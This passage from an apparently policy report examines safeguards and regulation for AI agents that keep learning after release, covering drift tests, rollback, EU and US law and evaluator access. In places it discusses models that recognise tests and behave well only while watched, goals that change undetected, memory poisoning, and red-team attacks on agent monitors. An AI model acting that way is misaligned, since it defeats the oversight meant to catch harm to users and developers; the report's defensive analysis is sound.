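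Even then, the cause may be a bad habit or a misreading of the contract. The vendor would need to see the same preference across different tasks, for example if the model hides a delay from a client and also agrees with a client's wrong calculation. The vendor should also read the model's written reasoning where available, though it may leave out what matters.

Two problems make these tests unreliable. The developer has to guess which goals might have changed, so it may never test the one that did. A model that recognises the test could also behave as its developer wants during it. So although failing is good evidence of a problem, a system whose goals have changed may still pass.

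### Evaluating the whole trajectory

All these monitors examine a change after it has happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators also predict changes by letting a copy of the system learn in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before release. Evaluators would give the copy many different histories. They could write some of the inputs themselves, use simulated users who respond to what the system does, and sometimes let the system choose its next task. At regular intervals, they would pause its learning to test its abilities and tendencies.

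The invoicing vendor might run 200 copies of its agent through a simulated year. Some would work for careful accountants, others for impatient managers or for people attempting fraud. If three copies ended up helping with fraud, the vendor could look for what their histories had in common.

The results would also be training data for a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts how the system will behave from its current state and its next inputs. After release, the monitor could warn that an assistant was becoming less careful before the problem appeared in a test. It should also report the uncertainty of its forecasts and flag inputs that look like an attempt to manipulate the learning.

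Pacchiardi and colleagues give two main reasons why this might not work. The first is that the system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. Suppose two copies differ by 0.01 percentage points in how often they comply with harmful requests, and the difference doubles with every update. After ten updates, or about two days at Cursor's pace, they would differ by more than 10 points. Measuring the initial compliance rates ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four updates.

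The other doubt is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox may never reach the dangerous one. Even if all 200 simulated assistants stay honest, the vendor can't rule out a history that would make the next one dishonest, and an attacker could search for one.

Nobody knows how serious these problems are for real systems, so Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend testing current ones. They also suggest making systems' behaviour easier to predict, for instance by limiting how much a system can learn between evaluations. These choices would be voluntary, and a developer in a hurry might not make them.

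Even if Cursor's checkpoints fall outside their definition, Cursor would be a relatively easy place to start because it has one shared sequence of models to study, while a system that learned separately for each customer would have thousands.

### Pausing the learning and going back

A circuit breaker stops the learning automatically when a monitor raises an alarm. Pacchiardi and colleagues' version can also roll the system back, and it responds to a loss of predictability as well as to bad behaviour. Customers can keep using the last approved checkpoint while people investigate, so after a false alarm the developer loses some improvement but doesn't have to interrupt the service.

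Storage is unlikely to limit rollback. Cursor's technical report describes saving only the differences between successive versions of the weights during training, which total a few gigabytes even for a trillion-parameter model. If the five-hour updates were similar in size, a year of them would take up roughly 10 terabytes.

Choosing the right checkpoint is harder. The previous one may have nearly the same fault, so the developer has to test older versions until one passes. If the drift has been slow, restoring that version could mean losing months of improvement. With a log of the data used in each update, the developer could retrain the restored version without the examples that caused the problem, provided the developer can identify them.

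Rollback also leaves in place anything the faulty model wrote elsewhere. If it saved bad advice in clients' memory stores or skill files, the restored model may read that advice and follow it. The developer needs to search those stores and files for everything written since the fault began.

The developer can also limit drift during training. *Beyond Static Models* describes a general way to do this. Leaving out an optional term for stored preferences, the training minimises:

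error on current preferences + λ × departure from earlier behaviour

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour but also makes it learn less. Cursor used a similar penalty when it trained Composer 2. For a loop like Cursor's, the essay on continual learning also suggests a small amount of character training each day before the model goes back to users. Neither precaution would replace the tests, because a small overall change can still include a dangerous one.

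### A five-hour cycle and a four-week evaluation

Automated drift tests can fit into a five-hour cycle if the developer has enough computers to run them in parallel, but expert evaluations take too long. METR had four weeks to evaluate GPT-5, and Cursor's loop could produce 134 checkpoints in that time.

Releasing checkpoints less often would help, but it conflicts with Cursor's need for fresh data. If customers used the same checkpoint for four weeks, the training would have to stop after one update or continue on stale data. As a compromise, Cursor could give new checkpoints only to a small group of informed volunteers and give everyone else a version that had passed a full evaluation. The volunteers would supply the fresh data and bear most of the risk. There might be too few of them, since Cursor says its method needs large batches.

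The vendor could also set a limit on drift. It would fully evaluate one checkpoint, then release updates freely as long as the fast tests showed that they remained close to that checkpoint. Once an update crossed the limit, releases would stop until experts had evaluated the new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists such limits among its possible responses, but says none of these responses is fully developed. The limit also wouldn't catch changes in behaviour that the tests don't measure.

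### How long preparation takes

No developer appears to have published how long it took to build drift monitoring for live weight updates. A reasonable estimate is 35 to 90 days for a company that already has an automated way to test and release models. Choosing the behaviours and writing the tests and scoring programs might take 15 to 40 days. Measuring the tested version and setting the thresholds might then take 10 to 25 days, and connecting the alarms to the release system and practising a rollback could take another 10 to 25. Richter and colleagues have published their code, and Cursor already tests every checkpoint, so much of the work would be adding new tests to existing systems.

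There is no finished method for detecting changed goals. A developer could write some conflict tests within the same 90 days, but it couldn't know how many changed goals the tests would miss. To find out, it would need models whose goals had changed in a known way. Researchers can create such models, but a goal trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

Researchers first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, and in November 2026, more than 600 days later, they were still debating how robust the effect was. 600 days is therefore a sensible minimum estimate of the preparation time for a reliable detector of changed goals, with no upper limit. Such a detector may be impossible to build, at least for a model that can recognise when someone is testing it.

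### The margin for weight updates

The table uses the same 20-day confirmation delay as before. All figures are in days.

| Warning | Lead time | Margin for drift tests | Margin for detecting changed goals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tab post to live training of Composer 1.5 | 142–195 | +32 to +140 | −425 or worse |
| Composer post to live training of Composer | 0 or less | −55 or worse | −620 or worse |
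| Composer post to a general assistant, with no release by 26 November 2026 | At least 245 | At least +135 | Positive only if the lead time exceeds 620 |

The first row shows a positive warning time for drift tests only if a team treated Tab, an autocomplete tool, as a sign of what would happen to a coding agent. If Cursor was already training the first Composer on live use in October 2025, even that team would have been 8 to 63 days late. Tab's users may have had no warning, since the post about it described a system already in use.

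Teams have so far had enough time to prepare drift tests before the release of a general assistant, and Google's announcement of Nested Learning gave them an even earlier reason to start. But that time helps only teams that began the work. If a release came without another public sign, a team that had waited for it before starting would be 55 to 110 days late. For changed goals, a team that started when the Composer post appeared would be ready in time only if the release came no earlier than December 2027.

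## What the law requires and when regulators can act

A regulator that waits for a sign of continual learning before proposing a new law will almost certainly be too late. The European Union took 1,198 days to bring its AI Act into force and 250 days to amend it, but the first report of auto-dream came only 43 days before the preview of dreaming. Official guidance on existing law can come much sooner. What regulators can do in time therefore depends largely on whether current rules cover memories, skill files and weight updates. For most products, the rules cover these only in part.

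### When the EU's high-risk rules apply

The AI Act puts its most detailed duties on the providers (usually the developers) of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as choosing between job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The design studio's invoicing assistant would probably not be high-risk, but if its vendor also sold a hiring assistant that ranked applicants and remembered which ones each manager preferred, that assistant would be.

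The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before the first of these dates and postponed both sets of duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

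A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the vendor releases the hiring assistant with a memory in November 2027, what the assistant stores there may change its rankings every week while its design stays the same. On a literal reading, the assistant could remain exempt for years. If the vendor instead added the memory in 2028, regulators would have a much better case that the design had changed. Developers therefore have a reason to release learning features before the duties begin.

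### Logs and feedback loops

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs are for identifying when the system may have become risky or changed substantially, and for helping the provider and the customer monitor it in use.

Article 12 also lists the minimum log entries for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as the time of each use and the people who checked the result, but it has no such list for memories or skill files. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A vendor might therefore log each ranking of applicants but not the saved note that changed the ranking. That would be hard to defend, because the log would not show when or why the system changed. Article 19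 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, so if saved notes count as logged events, a memory store with a 30-day history would not be enough.

Article 15(4) of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Suppose the hiring assistant saves a preference for graduates of one university because managers often choose them. It then ranks those graduates higher, managers hire more of them, and the new hires seem to confirm the preference.

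Whether Article 15(4) covers this example depends on what counts as learning. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as applying to systems that update their parameters while in use. On that reading, Article 15(4) covers weight updates but not memories or skill files, which might still fall under Article 15(1)'s general requirement of accuracy and robustness.

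The broader reading seems stronger to me. The rule refers to AI systems, and the definition of an AI system in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, mentions "adaptiveness after deployment" but not parameters. A saved note also closely fits the description of a feedback loop, because the agent writes it as an output and later reads it as an input. However, a vendor could reasonably argue for the narrower reading until the European Commission or a court settles the question.

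The Act doesn't name attacks on a stored memory, such as memory poisoning. Article 15(5) requires protection against attacks that tamper with training data or pre-trained components, or that use inputs designed to cause mistakes. A poisoned note is closest to the last kind, since it reaches the model as part of its input.

### Which changes need a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

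Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and included it in the technical documentation. The table applies these rules to the hiring assistant.

| Change after release | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| It saves managers' preferences within limits set out in the original plan | No |
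| It gains an unplanned memory, which makes it less accurate for older applicants | Yes, if it no longer meets the accuracy requirement |
| It gains an unplanned memory, with no effect on compliance or purpose | No |
| Unplanned weight updates make it less robust against attack | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| It starts to decide which employees to dismiss | Yes, because its purpose has changed |

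A new memory or skill feature can therefore trigger a new assessment even if the system's model is unchanged. This is the clearest way EU law covers learning outside the model's weights.

But a regulator may not hear about the change. For hiring and most other listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. It is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial, which it can do well only if it tests the effect. A regulator might first learn of the change from a complaint or from the provider's report of a serious incident. According to the preamble reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers' monitoring after release should help to catch risks from systems that keep learning. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on planning that monitoring. Publishing on that date would leave providers 91 days before the first high-risk duties begin.

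It is also unclear how specific a plan for future learning must be. The vendor can't list every note the hiring assistant will save, but it could specify what kinds of information the assistant may store, which decisions that information may affect, and how far the assistant's accuracy may move before learning stops. If the vendor promised only that the assistant would improve with use, it would not have determined any change in advance.

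Even outside assessors may have little experience with language model agents that keep learning. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for the types of AI an assessment body is competent to examine, but none specifically covers these agents. The code for systems that learn from their environment is in a category that excludes generative AI, and agentic AI has a separate code.

### General-purpose models that change after release

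A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which most agents are built on. Its duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out just 15 days earlier.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that anything the original provider does to a model after its main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A provider could update the weights every five hours for a year and legally still have one model, however much its behaviour had drifted. The provider's duties still cover changes made after release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* points out. But because no update counts as the release of a new model, regulators don't get the obvious occasion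 to look that a release would give them.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification. Trajectory, a start-up that retrains open models on customers' data, would probably stay well below this threshold. If each update used 0.01% of the original computing power, it would take 3,334 updates to pass one-third, even if they were all counted together. At one update every five hours, that would take nearly 23 months.

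Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities. It also notes that few current modifications are expected to reach the one-third threshold.

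Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

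The Code is better suited to continual learning than the one-third test. A company that signs it must update a model's risk report when there is reason to think its earlier case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools and material changes in how the model is built into other systems. A memory feature could count as the last of these, and a large enough set of skills might too. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

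It is hard to decide when a change is material. If a model's weights are updated every five hours, each update could be too small to count as material, but a month of them might add up to a significant change. The six-monthly update would eventually cover this drift, but by then a model on Cursor's schedule could have had more than 870 new checkpoints. Even a report sent promptly would reach the regulator close to the release, so it would give little or no lead time.

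### What the AI Office can do now

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus also strengthened the Office's powers over systems built on a company's own model, such as the Claude app. The Office is now the sole supervisor of most of these systems. It can order the company to give it access, explain how the system works and keep relevant data. It can also inspect offices and bring in outside experts. It can use these powers before opening a formal investigation. A company that refuses to cooperate can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

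National authorities still supervise most products built on another company's model, which would include the studio's assistant if its vendor bought access to Claude. A national authority that suspects a problem with a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which is nearly three times as long as the warning time for dreaming.

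These powers need no new legislation, so they are the fastest way for the EU to respond. But the Office can use them only to enforce duties already in the Act. For example, it could ask Anthropic how dreaming works, but the high-risk rules would not let it require poisoning defences in an ordinary invoicing product.

### Use inside the company

The AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke's copy, excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Putting a system into service includes a provider's own use of it, but only in the EU and for its intended purpose. The Act would therefore cover a company that built a hiring assistant and used it on applicants in Paris, but not engineers in San Francisco who tried out a coding agent with an unreleased memory feature.

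California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further on internal use. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the Office in writing.

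This could give a regulator earlier notice than anything in the EU Act, since a company might use a learning agent internally for months before releasing it. But the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could conclude that a memory that redirects invoice payments falls far below that threshold, and leave the feature out of the summary.

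SB 53 also requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Frequent weight updates could eventually count as a substantial modification, but adding a memory or skill feature around an unchanged model doesn't clearly trigger a report. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, which might catch a questionable decision about what is substantial.

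New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it largely follows California's approach, so it probably leaves the same gap for features outside the model.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve changes to medical devices in advance. A device's maker normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA instead reviews a set of future changes together with the device.

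The maker files a description of the specific changes it expects to make, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The assessment includes how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the maker to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version without another review, as long as that version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. If it finds fewer, the maker has to keep the old version. Adding tumour detection would normally require a new submission.

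The FDA's approach is close to the exception in Article 43, but the FDA examines the plan before the maker can use it, while most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will approve their own. A vendor under commercial pressure could easily give itself more room for changes than an outside reviewer would allow.

The approach suits weight updates to a narrow product, because the maker can test every version on the same task. The FDA could ask the maker of the stroke program for one accuracy figure, but no single figure could summarise the safety of a general assistant with thousands of uses. The approach would also be harder to apply to a memory that develops differently for each customer. A plan for such a memory might have to limit what the agent can store and do, instead of predicting how well it will perform.

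The FDA took about five years and eight months to settle this policy. It published a discussion paper in April 2019, received explicit authority from Congress in December 2022, issued draft guidance in April 2023, and released the final guidance on AI devices in December 2024. But by 2020 it had already accepted a plan of this kind for heart ultrasound software. A regulator that already reviews individual products can therefore experiment long before its general policy is ready, while an AI regulator without that power would have to wait for a law.

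### Whether rules should focus on the model

Under both SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models, coverage depends first on the model and the computing power used to train it. Caputo warned in January 2025 that this approach would become less effective as companies found other ways to improve AI. He also pointed out that the EU's rules refer to "models", while systems and agents may become significant sources of risk in their own right.

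Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *Position*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which these rules cover. They observe that a developer tests a model before release on the assumption that training has largely fixed what it can do. But other people can then connect the model to new tools, give it more computing time or combine it with private data. These additions are often cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a good method once somebody publishes it. The developer can't test every combination in advance.

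Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning as a likely future addition to this list, and say it typically requires changing the model's parameters. Memories and skill files would fit better in their category of "systems gain", which covers improvements from the software around a model. In either case, a model that was safe when tested could become part of an unsafe system.

One objection Goemans and colleagues discuss is that the model still limits what the whole system can do. The most impressive results from added software have mostly used the best models, so regulating those models may still be the most effective approach. The *Pokémon Red* example partly supports this, because the newer model made much better use of its notes. Goemans and colleagues reply that they want to add to model-based rules, not replace them, and that cheap improvements allow more people to reach a dangerous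 level of capability even if the best models stay ahead.

Some risks of continual learning don't depend on the system becoming more capable, so the objection about capability doesn't apply to them. For example, a false bank account number in the studio's memory makes a harmful payment more likely without making the assistant better at anything, and no test of the model alone would find the false number.

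The other, more serious objection is that rules for systems, companies and cloud services are too difficult or would create a confusing patchwork. There are far more products built on models than there are models, and most of those products need no special safety rules. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue only that governments should start preparing before model-based rules have clearly failed. The EU's definition of substantial modification shows that a rule can cover the whole system, but so far it applies only to high-risk uses.

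### How long a new rule takes

The table shows how long several rules took, or have taken so far. The date of the AI Act proposal comes from the European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), and the date of the Omnibus proposal comes from *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, a guide by the compliance company Compliance Kit.

| Rule, guidance or standard | Start | End | Days |
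|---|---|---|---:|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Consultation, 22 April 2025 | Published, 18 July 2025 | 87 |
| Digital Omnibus | Proposed, 19 November 2025 | In force, 27 July 2026 | 250 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduced, January 2025 | In force, 1 January 2026 | About 360 |
| EU AI Act | Proposed, 21 April 2021 | In force, 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties | Proposed, 21 April 2021 | Due, 2 December 2027 | 2,416 |
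| FDA policy on change control plans | Discussion paper, April 2019 | Final guidance, December 2024 | About 2,070 |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | Requested, 22 May 2023 | Still delayed, 8 July 2026 | At least 1,143 |

The Omnibus was probably faster than most amendments because its main effect on high-risk systems was to postpone duties that had not yet begun. It also added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026, 378 days after the Omnibus was proposed.

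The standards also cause delay. The Commission requested them in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. More than a year after that deadline, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. A legal duty to control learning would be delayed in the same way if nobody had agreed on how to test whether a provider had met it.

### The margin for regulators

Regulators need to do the same subtraction as safety teams. The next table, with all figures in days, uses the earlier 20-day confirmation delay, which is optimistic for a public authority. It also uses response times of 87 days for guidance, 250 for an amendment and 1,198 for a new law.

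| Warning | Lead time | Margin for guidance | Margin for an amendment | Margin for a new law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First report of auto-dream to dreaming's preview | 43 | −64 | −227 | −1,175 |
| Claude app memory, from Team plans to all users | 172 | +65 | −98 | −1,046 |
| Open skill standard to Anthropic's smart reports | 266 | +159 | −4 | −952 |
| Cursor's Tab post to live training of Composer 1.5 | 142–195 | +35 to +88 | −128 to −75 | −1,076 to −1,023 |
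| Nested Learning, with no known product by 26 November 2026 | At least 384 | At least +277 | At least +114 | Positive only if the lead time exceeds 1,218 |

Only guidance would have been ready in time for any of the completed releases. Even this overstates the time available, because the 87 days exclude any work the Commission did before opening the consultation. Developers would also need time to respond. For the Claude app's memory, the 65-day margin is enough for the quickest basic poisoning defences, which take about 30 days, but not for those that take 90.

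Guidance also can't create a duty that the law doesn't contain. The Commission could clarify that saved memories count as learning under Article 15(4), or that logs must include changes to skill files. These clarifications would help with the hiring assistant from December 2027, but they wouldn't make the invoicing assistant high-risk.

Weight updates to a general assistant are the only case in which legislators may still have time to act. If a government had started work on an amendment 20 days after Google announced Nested Learning, and had moved as fast as the EU did with the Omnibus, the amendment would have been in force by August 2026. If its new duties, like the bans in the Omnibus, applied 378 days after work began, they would start on 10 December 2026, two weeks after the last date on which no assistant of this kind was known.

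## What to build before a signal and what to build after one

New laws take years, so most of the preparation falls to developers and to the companies that build products on their models. They should start building a safeguard before any signal appears if several kinds of continual learning would need it, or if it would take longer to build than the warning time is likely to allow. Other safeguards can wait for a sign of a particular kind of continual learning, provided somebody has decided beforehand what to do when that sign appears.

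### Safeguards that several routes share

A shared record gives every lasting change an identifier and lists the earlier changes it came from, so the vendor can trace the false bank account number from the original email to everything it affected. Separate logs for notes, skills and weights would each show only part of that path. With the whole path, the vendor can delete the note, withdraw the skill and restore an earlier checkpoint together. If the vendor missed one, the agent could relearn the number from what was left.

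The third shared safeguard is monitoring what agents do, such as making payments, sending messages and changing files. Monitoring can stop a payment to the wrong account no matter where the agent stored the account number. But monitors need testing too. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent-monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October another three-week exercise, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found new vulnerabilities at OpenAI. METR argues that as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, developers should treat the tools used to observe them as security-critical infrastructure.

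| Safeguard | Routes | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Record of every lasting change | All | Now |
| Rollback of notes, skills and weights together | All | Now |
| Monitoring of agents' actions | All | Now |
| Research on adaptive attackers and changed goals | Mainly memory and weights | Now, because it may take over 600 days |
| Checks on writing and reading memories | Retrieval memory | At a signal |
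| Tests for skills that agents write | Skill files | At a signal |
| Drift tests for every checkpoint | Weight updates | At a signal |

The last three rows apply to routes that a company doesn't use yet. A company whose agents already have a memory has no signal left to wait for.

### What each kind is worth

Under the cost-loss rule, a safeguard is worth building when the expected saving exceeds the cost. Suppose a shared record would cost the invoicing vendor $3 million and prevent $10 million of damage on each route its product came to use. Without a signal, the vendor estimates the chance of using each route within a year at 20% for retrieval memory, 15% for skill files and 5% for weight updates. The expected savings are $2 million, $1.5 million and $0.5 million. None of these covers the cost alone, but they total $4 million, so the vendor should build the record now.

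Drift tests help only if continual learning comes through weight updates. Suppose they cost $2.5 million and would avoid $10 million of damage in that case. At a 5% chance of weight updates, the expected saving is $0.5 million, which is less than the tests cost, so the vendor should wait. If a signal raises the chance to 60%, the expected saving is $6 million and the vendor should start building them. Even if the vendor had only a 50% chance of finishing in time, and late tests avoided no damage, the expected saving would be $3 million, still more than the cost.

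Some cheap work is still worth doing before a signal appears. If drafting the tests now raised the chance of finishing in time from 50% to 90%, it would be worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $200,000. That could justify paying an engineer to choose the behaviours and write the first tests, while the vendor puts off the more expensive work. These figures are invented, but a company can replace them with its own.

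### How a trigger works

A trigger is a decision made in advance about what to do when a sign appears. It needs a named indicator, a threshold for acting, an owner, an action and a deadline. The owner should be one person, because a team can easily notice a new setting in a developer's software and assume someone else is dealing with it.

Anthropic replaced one of its thresholds with a "checkpoint" in 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further tests and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require Anthropic to apply them. A checkpoint suits early signs of continual learning, which are often wrong. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, similarly begins with tests that take few resources and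 sets lower thresholds before the hazardous ones.

Anthropic's current policy also requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start with that determination, a slow decision postpones the deadline. A deadline triggered by a sign of continual learning should instead run from the day the sign became public, so that it includes the time the team spends confirming the sign.

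The deadline also has to be realistic. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

The table gives a trigger for each route, assuming the invoicing vendor has already built the shared record, labelled the sources of its agents' memories and drafted its drift tests.

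| | Retrieval memory | Skill files | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A memory setting in the developer's software | A setting that lets agents save their work as skills | Terms allowing updates between versions, or live training of a narrower product |
| Chance of release within a year | Over 10% | Over 15% | Over 25% |
| Owner | Head of security | Lead engineer for the agent | Head of testing |
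| Action | Add and test checks on writing and reading | Build tests for new skills and practise a withdrawal | Set alarm levels and connect them to the release system |
| Deadline after the sign | 80 days | 55 days | 70 days |
| If the work is late | Agents can read memories but not write them | Agents can use approved skills but not write new ones | Keep the last tested checkpoint |

Each deadline allows 20 days for confirmation, plus the slowest estimate for the remaining work. For retrieval memory, that total is 37 days longer than the 43-day warning for dreaming, so the vendor needs the fallback in the last row. The vendor can probably apply the first two fallbacks itself, but for the third it needs the model's developer to keep the old checkpoint available.

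### Ways to gain time

A developer can lengthen its preview, which gives everyone except the first users more time. This works best if the developer limits the number of users, tells them which safeguards are missing, and ends the preview when those safeguards pass their tests instead of on a preset date.

It can also give outsiders advance notice. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's support for independent tests of early checkpoints before release, starting with GPT-4. To test a memory or skill feature, evaluators also need the software around the model, with learning switched on, and enough time for the agent to learn something.

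Private notice would also remove the confirmation delay, because the developer knows its own plans. If Anthropic had given 90 days' notice of dreaming, a team that needed 30 to 90 days to build a basic poisoning defence would have finished on time or up to 60 days early. But the notice has to reach the people who build the defence. A developer that told only its evaluators would need to let them warn its business customers, or warn those customers itself under a confidentiality agreement.

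Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory could notice a feature while only the staff were using it. They would depend less on the developer to tell them about it, but would still need permission to warn others.

The most reliable way to gain time is to make the release conditional on a finished safeguard. The margin then can't be negative, however wrong the forecasts were. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes existing policies with conditions for halting development or deployment when a developer's safeguards are insufficient. These conditions are hard to enforce when a competitor is about to release the same feature.

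An outside authority could do this. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. His four risk areas were cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Weight updates that changed a model's goals might count as loss of control, but a poisoned memory in an invoicing assistant probably wouldn't fit any of the four.

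### What developers promised and did in 2026

Anthropic weakened its promise of conditional release when it rewrote its scaling policy in February. The earlier version committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to delay only models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and only in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause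 in other circumstances.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewritten policy broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. Both points favour modest promises that a developer can keep. Holding back a learning feature could be such a promise, because the developer could still release its new model on time with the feature switched off for two months. Competition would make this harder if the feature were the main reason to buy the product.

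The policy doesn't mention continual learning. Its goals for safety work include an "eyes on everything" system, which would keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for problems. The system would probably cover live weight updates, since they are a form of training, but not notes that a customer's agent saves. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

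In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

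Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

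METR still has no access to customer data or model architecture. These restrictions protect privacy and trade secrets, but they may also keep an evaluator from seeing much of what it would need to assess continual learning. Customer data could include the contents of agents' memories and the interactions used to update the weights, and a design like Google's nested memory is an architecture. METR could perhaps find out that a model had such a feature but be unable to check what the model had learned through it.

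Anthropic's other evaluators have less access or closer business ties to the company. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

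Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes that it falls well short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to some of its staff.

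These projects could reveal live weight updates, especially if the training run METR examines uses customers' data. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those results would give outsiders the earliest warning. The published accounts of the pledges and the four projects don't mention continual learning.

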